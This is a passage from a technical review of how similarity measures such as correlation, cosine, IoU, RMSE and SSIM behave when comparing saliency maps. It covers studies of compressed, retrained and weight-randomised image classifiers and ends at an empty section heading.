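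Earth mover's distance takes account of how far apart salient regions are, but it is insensitive to fine detail. Bylinskii and colleagues took maps of human gaze, set randomly chosen pixels with above-average values to zero, and compared the results with the originals. They expressed each loss as a percentage of the gap between the best possible score and chance. When half of those pixels were removed, the loss was 61 per cent for the sum of minima (the measure from the study of object affordances), 30 per cent for Pearson correlation and 3 per cent for earth mover's distance. The last loss was small because mass only had to move a short distance from the remaining pixels to fill the holes. This insensitivity is useful when scattered differences are noise, but not when the aim is to compare fine texture.

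The measure can also give a good score to a map that highlights nothing relevant. Bylinskii and colleagues found that when people look at several places, a prediction that falls between them scores better than one that captures only some. Suppose three equal hot spots lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 90 pixels. A map that correctly marks one corner has a distance of 60, while a map that marks the empty centre has a lower distance of 52. Cosine similarity ranks the two maps the other way, with 0.58 for the corner and 0 for the centre. With only two hot spots, marking one of them and marking the midpoint give the same distance. An explanation method that always drew a blob in the middle of the image could therefore score well on this distance measure.

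Finally, earth mover's distance is slow to compute. Two maps of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, and the best transport plan depends on all of them together. Bylinskii and colleagues first shrink both maps to 1/32 of their size, and still find that it takes more computation than any other measure they tested.

### Sanity checks on similarity measures

The pairs so far were constructed to make the measures disagree, so they can't show how often a measure would fail on ordinary data. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested similarity measures more systematically. It used the neuron activations and concept labels described earlier instead of saliency maps, but the formulas are the same, with inputs in place of pixels.

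The paper starts from the concept that best fits each neuron and damages its labels in two ways. The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, as if the concept were too narrow. The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, as if the concept were too broad. A good measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. The paper rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1, then counts how often the score falls by more than 0.001.

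It ran both tests on neurons from eight settings, covering image and language models, with these results for the measures most relevant to saliency maps:

| Measure | Score fell when half the labels were missing | Score fell when labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

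The pass mark was 90 per cent, both in this test and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. Only five of the 18 measures passed every test: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve.

RMSE was not among the 18, but accuracy is closely related to it. For lists of zeros and ones, each mismatch adds 1 to the sum of squared differences, so accuracy equals 1 − RMSE². If a concept occurs in a share γ of the inputs and the neuron matches it perfectly, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by γ/2, and doubling them lowers it by γ. Both drops approach zero as the concept gets rarer.

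The same calculation applies to masks. If one mask loses half its pixels at random, or gains as many again, its cosine with the original falls to 0.707 and its IoU to 0.5, whatever its size. The RMSE depends on how much of the image the original covers:

| Share of the image in the original mask | RMSE, half the pixels missing | RMSE, twice as many pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.224 | 0.316 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.100 |
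| 0.01% | 0.007 | 0.010 |

RMSE would pass the tests on perfectly matched neurons at every frequency the paper simulated, because the square root makes even the smallest of these changes exceed 0.001. Real neurons never match that well. If the RMSE is already 0.1, removing half the labels of a concept that occurs in 0.01 per cent of inputs raises it by only about 0.00025.

Accuracy's results also depend on the amount of damage. In a vision transformer, accuracy detected extra labels for 16 per cent of neurons when the number of labels grew by a third, 63 per cent when it doubled, and nearly all when it tripled. It never detected missing labels in that network, even when two thirds were missing.

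Random damage may not resemble real mistakes, so the paper repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories, such as a parent class in the WordNet dictionary. It describes the results as essentially identical. The measures that passed before passed again, but the figure for accuracy rose from 46 to 71 per cent, so random labels may overstate the weakness of accuracy as a measure.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, as the paper says. Cosine similarity passed them but still broke down when the researchers added a constant to every activation. The tests also can't reveal the problem with shifted hot spots, because the inputs in a dataset have no spatial arrangement. In saliency maps, extra pixels usually appear next to the object rather than at random across the image.

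Spearman correlation probably also fails on saliency maps. According to the paper, it fails because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, yet their order still affects the score. Similarly, most pixels have low saliency in both maps being compared, but their order still counts. Suppose two maps of 100 pixels have the same ten hot pixels in the same order, and the other 90 contain only tiny, independent noise. The RMSE is close to 0, the cosine similarity is close to 1 and the top-10% IoU is 1, but the Spearman correlation averages only 0.27.

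## Experiments on trained networks that used several measures

Constructed maps show that two measures can disagree, but not whether they do so on the maps researchers compare in practice. The quantisation study by Rabbi and colleagues is useful for checking this because it scores every pair of maps by Pearson correlation, SSIM and the IoU of top-20% masks. It does not use cosine similarity or RMSE.

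### Networks stored at lower precision

Rabbi and colleagues took five pretrained image classifiers and trained them further to distinguish pizza from steak in 1,250 photographs, and images labelled "bike" from those labelled "bicycle" in 1,000 photographs from Bangladesh. They then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits without retraining, choosing the rounded weights so that each layer's output changed as little as possible. The table gives the average similarity between each network's saliency maps before and after rounding, with Pearson correlation first and IoU second.

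| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 / 0.881 | 0.975 / 0.876 | 0.987 / 0.799 | 0.984 / 0.780 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 / 0.882 | 0.958 / 0.778 | 0.963 / 0.692 | 0.831 / 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 / 0.641 | 0.715 / 0.482 | 0.825 / 0.432 | 0.556 / 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 / 0.571 | 0.748 / 0.506 | 0.384 / 0.168 | 0.284 / 0.146 |
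| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 / 0.473 | 0.593 / 0.426 | 0.228 / 0.143 | 0.109 / 0.128 |

Correlation and IoU agree at the extremes. DenseNet161's LIME maps barely changed at 8 bits, with a correlation of 0.987 and an IoU of 0.799. EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps at 4 bits had a correlation of 0.109 and an IoU of 0.128, close to the 0.111 expected for unrelated masks of this size.

When agreement is intermediate, how strong it appears depends more on the measure. ResNet18's LIME maps at 8 bits have a correlation of 0.825, which looks like strong agreement, but their masks share only about 60 per cent of their pixels (an IoU of 0.432).

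Within one explanation method, both measures rank the networks in almost the same order. Rabbi and colleagues also compared the 8-bit networks with the 4-bit ones, which makes three comparisons for each method and six in all. The orders match in five of the six. In the sixth, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 swap places, but their IoUs there are 0.470 and 0.474, so the swap means little. SSIM added almost no information in this study, because it ranks the networks exactly as Pearson correlation does in all six comparisons, and its averages never differ from the correlations by more than 0.073.

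Pearson correlation and IoU more often rank two results differently when one comes from Grad-CAM and the other from LIME. VGG19's LIME maps at 4 bits have a higher correlation than MobileNetV2's Grad-CAM maps at 8 bits (0.831 against 0.811) but a lower IoU (0.439 against 0.571). Pairing each of the ten Grad-CAM results in the table with each of the ten LIME results gives 100 comparisons, and the two measures give opposite rankings in 15 of them. In all 15, the LIME result has the higher correlation and the Grad-CAM result has the higher IoU.

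The results for DenseNet161 alone show that the choice of measure can change which maps appear more affected by quantisation. Its Grad-CAM maps changed more than its LIME maps when measured by correlation, but less when measured by IoU.

### Why correlation and IoU can rank the same results differently

Averaging may be part of the cause. If two maps have normally distributed values and a correlation of 0.81, their top-20% masks have an IoU of about 0.49. If half of the images instead have a correlation of 0.98 and the other half 0.64, the mean correlation is still 0.81, but the IoUs are about 0.80 and 0.35, with a mean of 0.58. IoU rises steeply as the correlation nears 1, so the images with a correlation of 0.98 raise the mean IoU more than the others lower it.

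MobileNetV2's Grad-CAM correlations at 8 bits vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.229, compared with only 0.077 for VGG19's LIME maps at 4 bits. This greater variation could account for much of the Grad-CAM maps' advantage in IoU.

They can't account for all of it, because the LIME maps also have a lower IoU than expected. Normally distributed maps with a correlation of 0.831 would have an IoU of about 0.51, but VGG19's LIME maps have an IoU of 0.439. LIME's patches are a plausible reason, because a few strong patches can produce a high correlation, while a top-20% mask must also include weaker patches, whose order changes easily.

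The measures also differ in how far their scores can fall. Rabbi and colleagues report an effect size (the mean difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences) for how much closer the 8-bit maps are to the originals than the 4-bit maps are.

| Network and method | Effect size, Pearson | Effect size, IoU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| VGG19, Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.63 |
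| EfficientNet-B0, Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| MobileNetV2, LIME | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LIME | 0.88 | 0.29 |

VGG19's Grad-CAM maps are so similar to the originals that the correlation falls only from 0.982 to 0.958, while the IoU falls from 0.882 to 0.778. For EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps, the correlation halves, but the IoU falls only from 0.143 to 0.128 because it was already near chance at 8 bits.

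With Grad-CAM, the step down to 4 bits reduces agreement most for ResNet18 by both correlation and IoU. The second-largest drop is for EfficientNet-B0 by correlation, but for VGG19 by IoU.

Neither measure can show whether a map became fainter. That could matter for EfficientNet-B0, whose confidence in its answer fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits in one example from Rabbi and colleagues.

LIME's low scores also call for caution, because the method greys out patches at random and can give different maps for the same network on different runs. DenseNet161's results suggest that this noise can be small, but it may be larger for a network whose output changes little when patches are missing. Running LIME twice on the unchanged network would measure this noise.

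The new maps could find influential pixels nearly as well as the original maps despite low similarity to them. Rabbi and colleagues blacked out pixels from most to least important and tracked the network's confidence, then revealed them in the same order on a blurred image. A good map gives a large gap between the average confidence in the two tests. For EfficientNet-B0 with LIME, the gap was 0.156 for the original network and 0.141 at 4 bits, even though the two sets of maps were nearly unrelated. An image may contain several regions that are each enough for the prediction, so two maps could pick different regions and do equally well.

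### A distance that repeats the cosine

In an older study, *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) used both cosine similarity and a distance to compare Grad-CAM maps before and after they compressed a VGG16 network trained on PASCAL VOC 2012. They used distillation to train smaller networks, with a half, a quarter or an eighth of the channels, to imitate the original's outputs. They also pruned the original network, deleting the smallest weights over 16 rounds and retraining after each, until 97 per cent of the weights were gone.

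They also tested ways to keep the maps stable by adding a training penalty for differences between the compressed network's map and the original's. One version weights the channels by their gradients, as Grad-CAM does, and another also drops channels at random.

Park and colleagues added a normalised distance because cosine similarity measures only direction and misses differences in intensity. But the formula in their appendix divides each map by its own norm before subtracting, which removes those differences. The squared distance between maps of unit norm is 2(1 − cosine), so the second column of their results should contain the same information as the first.

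The printed numbers confirm this. (The last column below is a calculation from the printed cosines and doesn't appear in the paper.)

| Compressed network | Cosine | Reported distance | 100 × (1 − cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, half the channels | 0.705 | 29.84 | 29.5 |
| Distilled, a quarter | 0.650 | 35.52 | 35.0 |
| Distilled, an eighth | 0.563 | 44.10 | 43.7 |
| Pruned | 0.790 | 21.21 | 21.0 |
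| Pruned, with the random penalty | 0.920 | 7.826 | 8.0 |
| Distilled, an eighth, with the random penalty | 0.842 | 19.49 | 15.8 |

The paper's distillation and 97 per cent pruning results give 16 pairs of distance and cosine values, and in 15 of them the distance is within 0.6 of 100 × (1 − cosine). The reported distance appears to be squared, although the formula in the appendix has no square, because it rises by 48 per cent between the first and third rows and an unsquared distance would rise by only 22 per cent. The column may be a mean squared difference over a 14 × 14 map, multiplied by 10,000, which would give a factor of 102 instead of 100. In the paper's results on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the distances are on another scale but are again roughly proportional to 1 − cosine.

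The last row, for the random version, is the exception, because a distance of 19.49 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.81, not the 0.842 reported. On the same small network, the gradient-weighted penalty has a cosine of 0.813 and a distance of 19.04, so the random version is better by cosine and worse by distance. The two measures must rank the methods the same way if both averages cover the same images, so a misprint is more likely than a real difference in what the measures capture.

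So the study has no evidence about intensity, and its penalty does nothing to preserve it, because the penalty also divides each map by its norm. The improvement in cosines is unsurprising because the penalty directly rewards a high cosine. Overlap with object outlines is more independent evidence. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the smallest distilled network scored 78.74 without the penalty and 88.06 with the random version, compared with 88.79 for the original network.

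Cosine similarity can also stay high when the maps get worse. On ImageNet, deleting 60 per cent of the weights left a cosine of 0.975 between the maps, but the overlap with object outlines fell from 81.64 to 76.01. Park and colleagues note that most ImageNet pictures have a single object in the centre. Two maps that both highlight the centre will have a high cosine whether or not they agree on the details.

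### Retrained and pruned networks

In their study of image authenticity, Re Depaolini and Hasson report both Pearson correlation and IoU at three mask sizes, so readers can see the effect of the threshold. For each of 138 test images, they compared all 45 pairs of maps from a network's ten training runs.

| Network and method | Pearson | IoU, top 5% | IoU, top 15% | IoU, top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
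| Barlow Twins, Grad-CAM | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| EfficientNetB3, Grad-CAM | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet161, Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Barlow Twins, LIME | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| VGG19, LIME | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNetB3, LIME | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated masks | | 0.026 | 0.081 | 0.143 |

(Barlow Twins is a network that learned from unlabelled images.)

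Four of the six networks have a Grad-CAM correlation of 0.99, but their top-5% IoUs are between 0.77 and 0.81, so roughly one in eight of the most important pixels still differs. The correlation is near-perfect because only the add-on was retrained, so the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines were identical in all ten versions and only their weights could change. Retraining the whole network would be a harder test.

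IoU rises with mask size in every row, and chance explains only some of the increase. When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, the score for DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps still rises from 0.39 at the top 5 per cent to 0.51 at the top 25 per cent. The retrained versions seem to agree better on the broad region than on its peak.

The measures disagree here too, but much less than in the quantisation study. VGG19's LIME maps have a higher correlation than DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps (0.83 against 0.78) but slightly lower IoUs at 15 and 25 per cent. The Grad-CAM correlations again vary more between images, with a standard deviation of 0.20 against 0.04 for the LIME maps.

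One of the paper's findings depends on the measure used. Re Depaolini and Hasson asked whether images that people judge more authentic also get more consistent maps. For Barlow Twins on the test images, the effect was significant when they measured consistency by correlation (r = 0.31), but not when they used IoU at any mask size (r between 0.11 and 0.15). For EfficientNetB3, it was significant by correlation and by IoU at two of the three mask sizes. Barlow Twins also showed a significant effect on the training images with top-25% masks, so the effect on the test images may not be a fluke. Reporting only one measure would have made the finding, whether positive or negative, seem more certain.

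In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned two kinds of network that diagnose chest X-rays and skin lesions, removing up to 95 per cent of the weights by four methods. They compared the Grad-CAM maps with those of the unpruned network using only IoU, computed on top-20% masks. They also masked the most important regions in 20 steps and recorded how far the predicted probability of the disease fell.

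IoU declined gradually with SNIP and dropped at once with GraSP, the two pruning methods that use gradients to choose which weights to delete, but the masking score stayed fairly steady for both. Khalid and colleagues conclude that the regions a map highlights can change and still matter to the prediction, which is consistent with the deletion results for quantised networks.

The experiment can't show how much of the change in the saliency maps came from pruning. The researchers retrained the network after pruning with SNIP and GraSP, but not after the other two methods, which deleted the smallest weights or random ones. Retraining could change the maps even if no weights were removed. Comparing two unpruned networks trained with different random seeds would give a baseline.

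A low IoU also doesn't show how a map failed, because a nearly blank map and a map that strongly highlights the wrong organ could get the same score. When the researchers deleted the smallest 95 per cent of weights, at least 99 per cent of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses fell below 0.0001, and the maps became weak or diffuse.

### Comparing explanation methods

None of these image studies used RMSE to compare maps. The closest test is in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023), which used Euclidean distance. This equals RMSE multiplied by the square root of the number of features. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that perform equally well but solve the task in different ways.

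Müller and colleagues studied networks trained on news articles and three tables of measurements, not images. They trained 100 small networks on each table and 20 on the articles, varying only the initial weights, and kept those within 5 per cent of the best accuracy. They explained the predictions with five methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They compared the explanations by Euclidean distance and by how many of the top k features differed.

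When Müller and colleagues compared different networks under the same explanation method, one measure usually showed far more disagreement than the other, but which one depended on the dataset and the explanation method. They advise against relying on either measure alone.

That advice is reasonable, but the gap between the measures is hard to interpret. Euclidean distance has no fixed maximum, so wherever distances exceeded 1, they divided all of them by the largest. A single extreme pair of networks can then make every other pair look similar. The top-k measure has a fixed range, but random explanations still overlap by chance. For one table, for example, they kept 4 of 16 features, so two random explanations would share a quarter of their top features on average.

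They also compared explanation methods on the same network. For each network, they ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least similar, then compared the rankings across networks using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings.

| Dataset | Tau, top-k features | Tau, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Dry beans | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Breast cancer | 0.66 | 0.94 |
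| Radar signals | 0.63 | 0.95 |

Euclidean distance gives the more stable rankings, possibly because it is sensitive to the scale of the explanations. If one explanation has a norm of 10 and another a norm of 0.1, the distance between them is between 9.9 and 10.1, whatever features they highlight. If such differences in scale change little from one network to the next, a stable ranking could reflect the methods' units more than the features they highlight. Consistent with this, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which share the same units, were the closest pair for every network on all three tables.

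Sensitivity to size was useful in another part of the study, where Müller and colleagues ran the same explanation method ten times on the same network. Repeated KernelSHAP runs on the breast cancer data were about 83,000 apart on average with only 25 random samples per explanation, but 0.45 apart with 50. A distance of 83,000 is an obvious sign that the calculation broke down. Top-k overlap can't fall below 0, so it could have made the failure look like ordinary disagreement.

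People who use explanations at work tend to think of disagreement in terms of top features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them said that importance values from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. They counted the following as disagreement instead:

| Difference between two explanations | Interviewees |
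|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 |
| Different signs | 19 |
| Different order among the top features | 18 |
| Different order between particular features of interest | 16 |

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Three are feature agreement, rank agreement and sign agreement, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also uses. A fourth, signed rank agreement, requires shared features to match in both sign and rank. The last two compare the order of user-selected features, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair.

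The interviews are a good argument against using RMSE to compare LIME with Grad-CAM, but a weaker one against using it to compare two networks with the same method, because the values may then share units. The interviewees' examples also came from loan applications, where it matters to an applicant whether salary or credit score ranks higher. The order of two neighbouring pixels on a dog's ear hardly matters, so feature agreement carries over to images better than the measures based on rank.

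### What averages over images hide

Most of the scores above are averages over hundreds of images, and the images with the worst agreement may matter most. Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at images that the original network classified correctly and the quantised one got wrong. For these, the mean Grad-CAM correlation was negative for every network, from −0.051 to −0.626, and the mean IoU was generally below 0.12. The overall averages barely reflect this. If 3 per cent of images have an IoU of 0.1 and the rest have 0.9, the mean is still 0.876.

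The negative correlations may partly result from the task having only two classes. If each map explains its own network's answer, the maps for an image that the networks classify differently explain opposite classes. Evidence for one class is evidence against the other, so the highlighted regions should differ. Comparing maps of the same class from both networks would be a fairer test of whether the network had come to rely on different parts of the image.

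The standard deviation can reveal bad cases that the mean hides. For DenseNet161 at 8 bits, the mean correlations are similar, at 0.977 for Grad-CAM maps and 0.987 for LIME maps, but the standard deviations are 0.147 and 0.008. Because no correlation can exceed 1, Grad-CAM's mean and standard deviation are only possible together if at least one image has a correlation close to zero. For example, about 2.4 per cent of the images could have a correlation of 0.04 and the rest a correlation of 1.

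The choice of images also affects the average. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Park and colleagues scored each network only on the images it classified correctly, because they expected maps to degrade on the others and didn't want to penalise weaker networks. Each network's average therefore covers a different set of images. It also excludes images misclassified because of compression, where the quantisation study found the largest changes.

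In the medical study, rare diseases have little effect on the average scores. Khalid and colleagues computed their map scores on 500 images per dataset, keeping each disease as common as in the full test set. The rarest chest condition has 55 cases among 21,081 test images, so it would appear about once in the sample. They report no consistent difference in map stability between common and rare diseases, but they have very little evidence for the rarest ones. The masking score also excludes cases where the network gives the disease a probability below 1 per cent, so it would not fall if a pruned network stopped recognising a disease altogether.

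Even without such selection, an average can combine images with very different IoUs. In the authenticity study, DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps have a mean top-5% IoU of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.26. Images within one standard deviation of the mean have IoUs from 0.15 to 0.67, so their masks share from 26 to 80 per cent of their pixels.

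## Experiments with randomised networks

The randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and compares its saliency maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained the original network should change substantially. Low agreement is therefore the desired result, unlike in the studies of compressed and retrained networks. A sound explanation method can fail the test if the measure overstates agreement, and a useless one can pass if the measure understates it.

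### The test and its first results

Adebayo and colleagues randomise weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they start at the output layer and work down until every layer is random. In the independent version, they randomise one layer and leave the rest unchanged. They test an Inception v3 network, divided into 17 blocks and trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST).

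They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared their saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Dembinsky and colleagues note that later work has shuffled only a subset of the labels and used Kendall's tau to compare the maps.

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 and used four measures:

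- Spearman correlation of the absolute values;
- Spearman correlation of the signed values;
- SSIM;
- the Pearson correlation of the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a picture.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

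SSIM alone would not have led to these conclusions. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and the two methods that failed have similar SSIM scores, which are the highest of all the methods. The many zeros in Grad-CAM's maps may partly explain its high scores, because SSIM equals 1 on any patch that is zero in both maps.

### Signed or absolute values

The measures disagreed most about integrated gradients. This method starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and averages the gradient of the class score F along the straight path to the real image x. It then multiplies each average by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

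$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, their reply to that paper, traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. (Both had helped to invent the method.) They repeated the test on 50 MNIST images and got three very different answers:

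| How they compared the maps | Spearman correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The near-perfect correlation comes from the black pixels, which make up almost 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, the formula gives each of them a value of zero, whatever the network's weights. Taking absolute values ties these pixels for the lowest rank in both maps. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, Spearman correlation averages 3z/(3z + (1 − z)²). This average is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. With signed values, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and add almost nothing to the correlation.

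The plateau at 0.4 also has little to do with what the network learned. Once the weights are random, an integrated gradients map is roughly the image multiplied by random numbers, so bright pixels tend to get large values in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of such products and found an average correlation of 0.424.

Keeping the signs doesn't help every measure. Suppose 20 per cent of an image's pixels are equally bright and the rest are black, and two maps each multiply the image by independent, normally distributed noise:

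| Measure | Absolute values | Signed values |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.64 | 0 |
| RMSE, maps scaled to a mean square of 1 | 0.85 | 1.41 |
| IoU, top 10% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The IoU is six times the 0.053 expected for masks of pixels chosen at random from the whole image, whether or not the maps keep their signs, because neither mask ever includes black pixels. If the masks contained the top 20% of pixels by absolute saliency, both would include every bright pixel, and the IoU would be 1 for any pair of networks.

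Adebayo and colleagues answered in the later paper, which replaced the workshop version. They report Spearman correlation for both signed and unsigned maps, and agree that the signed correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. But they note that the outline of a bird remains visible in the maps after several blocks are randomised, so an analyst looking only at the picture could mistake a randomised network's map for a real explanation.

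Both sides are right about different uses of a map. The signed values respond to the network's weights, but an unsigned heatmap may mostly show the input. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualisation needs more work, and they limit their claim to one method and one dataset.

Sundararajan and Taly also found that the sum of the integrated gradients values, which tracks the class score, approached zero as they randomised the network. Scaling each map to a fixed range hides this change in magnitude.

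*LAYER* (2025), a study of how tissue layers contribute to a model's assessment of low back pain, takes a significant drop in average saliency after randomisation as confirmation that the maps depend on learned weights. The drop is weak evidence about the ranking of tissue layers, the study's main interest. If a random network's outputs are smaller, every tissue layer's saliency could shrink in proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

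### What unrelated noise would score

Suppose an explanation method ignored the network and drew fresh random noise every time. It explains nothing, so it ought to fail. Two such maps would get the following scores on average:

| Noise in both maps | RMSE | Cosine | IoU, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Absolute values of the same noise | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
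| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| (Identical maps) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This useless method gets a perfect result on signed cosine similarity. Its IoU is at the chance level, which is also normally the best possible result. With unsigned values, its cosine similarity is 0.64 or 0.75. A faithful method whose maps changed completely would get the same score if its values had the same distribution, so the score need not indicate a partial failure.

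RMSE is the hardest of the three measures to interpret. If each map is divided by its largest absolute value, the result depends on the number of pixels, because larger maps of normal noise tend to have larger extremes. The RMSE between two independent noise maps is then about 0.48 at 14 × 14 pixels and 0.32 at 224 × 224, so the coarser map would seem to have changed more even though both pairs are equally unrelated.

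Real maps probably contain both signal and noise. Let s be the share of each map's variance that is signal, and let ρ be the correlation between the signal before and after randomisation. If the noise in the two maps is independent, their Pearson correlation is

$$r = s\rho$$

Adding noise to any method's maps lowers r and so improves its result. For example, a noise-free method with ρ = 0.3 scores r = 0.3, but so does a method with ρ = 0.6 whose maps are half noise, even though its signal changed much less. Repeated runs on the trained network would measure the noise in LIME's maps, but not the noise in plain gradients, which are the same on every run.

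### Binder and colleagues' theorem

Binder and colleagues prove a more general result for SSIM. The covariance of the two maps appears in only one place in the SSIM formula, in the numerator. If the means are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

That is close to zero for maps with reasonable contrast. Independent noise has zero covariance, so no map that satisfies the theorem's conditions can do better than noise.

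Their supplement extends the argument to Spearman correlation and to mean squared error, both raw and after dividing each map by its root mean square. It doesn't name RMSE or cosine similarity, but both follow:

| Measure | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|
| SSIM | Yes, in the main theorem |
| Spearman correlation | Yes, in the supplement, using the covariance of the ranks |
| Mean squared error | Yes, in the supplement; zero covariance gives the largest error |
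| RMSE | Yes, because it is the square root of the mean squared error |
| Cosine similarity | Yes, because the scaled mean squared error equals 2(1 − cosine) |
| Top-k% IoU | Only in terms of the masks' covariance |

For IoU, suppose each mask covers a share p of the image. The share covered by both masks is then p² plus the covariance of the masks, and IoU rises with that share. If the covariance is non-negative, IoU is therefore lowest when the covariance is zero. However, two maps can have uncorrelated values and still have overlapping masks.

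The condition on the covariance matters because negatively correlated maps can have a cosine below zero and an even larger error. Binder and colleagues argue that the practical point still holds without it, since pure noise scores very close to zero.

SSIM can also be wrong in the opposite direction, giving unrelated maps a high score. For maps scaled to the range from −1 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0036. If a few extreme pixels set the scale and the rest of each map is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the expression above gives 0.95. A noisy method would then appear to fail the randomisation test because of its outliers.

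Binder and colleagues became interested in noise because the randomisation test ranked methods so differently from a patch-blurring test. For the blurring test, they took 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, replaced the 30 patches that each map rated highest with blurred copies, and recorded how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation found influential patches much better than gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients did. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than those last three methods.

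After randomisation, the scaled mean squared error for gradients and integrated gradients was close to 2, which corresponds to a cosine near 0. Earlier research had found that gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so Binder and colleagues suspect that noise helped these methods pass the randomisation test. The theorem shows only that this could happen. A faithful method would also get a cosine near 0 if its maps changed completely. Binder and colleagues concede that the blurring test is imperfect too, because partly blurred images are unlike those the network was trained on.

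### What randomisation leaves unchanged

A good map also need not change completely. Randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers working as before. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map has to give that pixel a low value both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept a VGG-16 network intact up to layer 12 and randomised everything above. In their example images, the surface of a lake and the grass were unimportant before and after.

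Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of activations, equal in number, and each activation in the strong group is at least five times as large as any in the weak group. If the weights are random and normally distributed, and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 6 per cent of the time.

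In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. Because the network had changed only slightly, a completely different saliency map would have misrepresented it.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method for explaining why a model places two inputs near each other or far apart, and tests the resulting saliency maps by shuffling the model's weights. The Spearman correlation with the original maps was 0.02 after shuffling all layers down to the fourth, but 0.92 after shuffling only the fourth. The high correlation could mean that the method is insensitive to changes in the fourth layer, or that this layer has little effect on the model's output here. Reporting how much the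 output changed would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Binder and colleagues also cite studies in which the same method performed very differently when the model or task changed. They don't reject the test's principle, but they would use it only to check whether randomisation affects a method's maps, not to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, similarly treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient for calling something an explanation.

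### Calibration with random pairs

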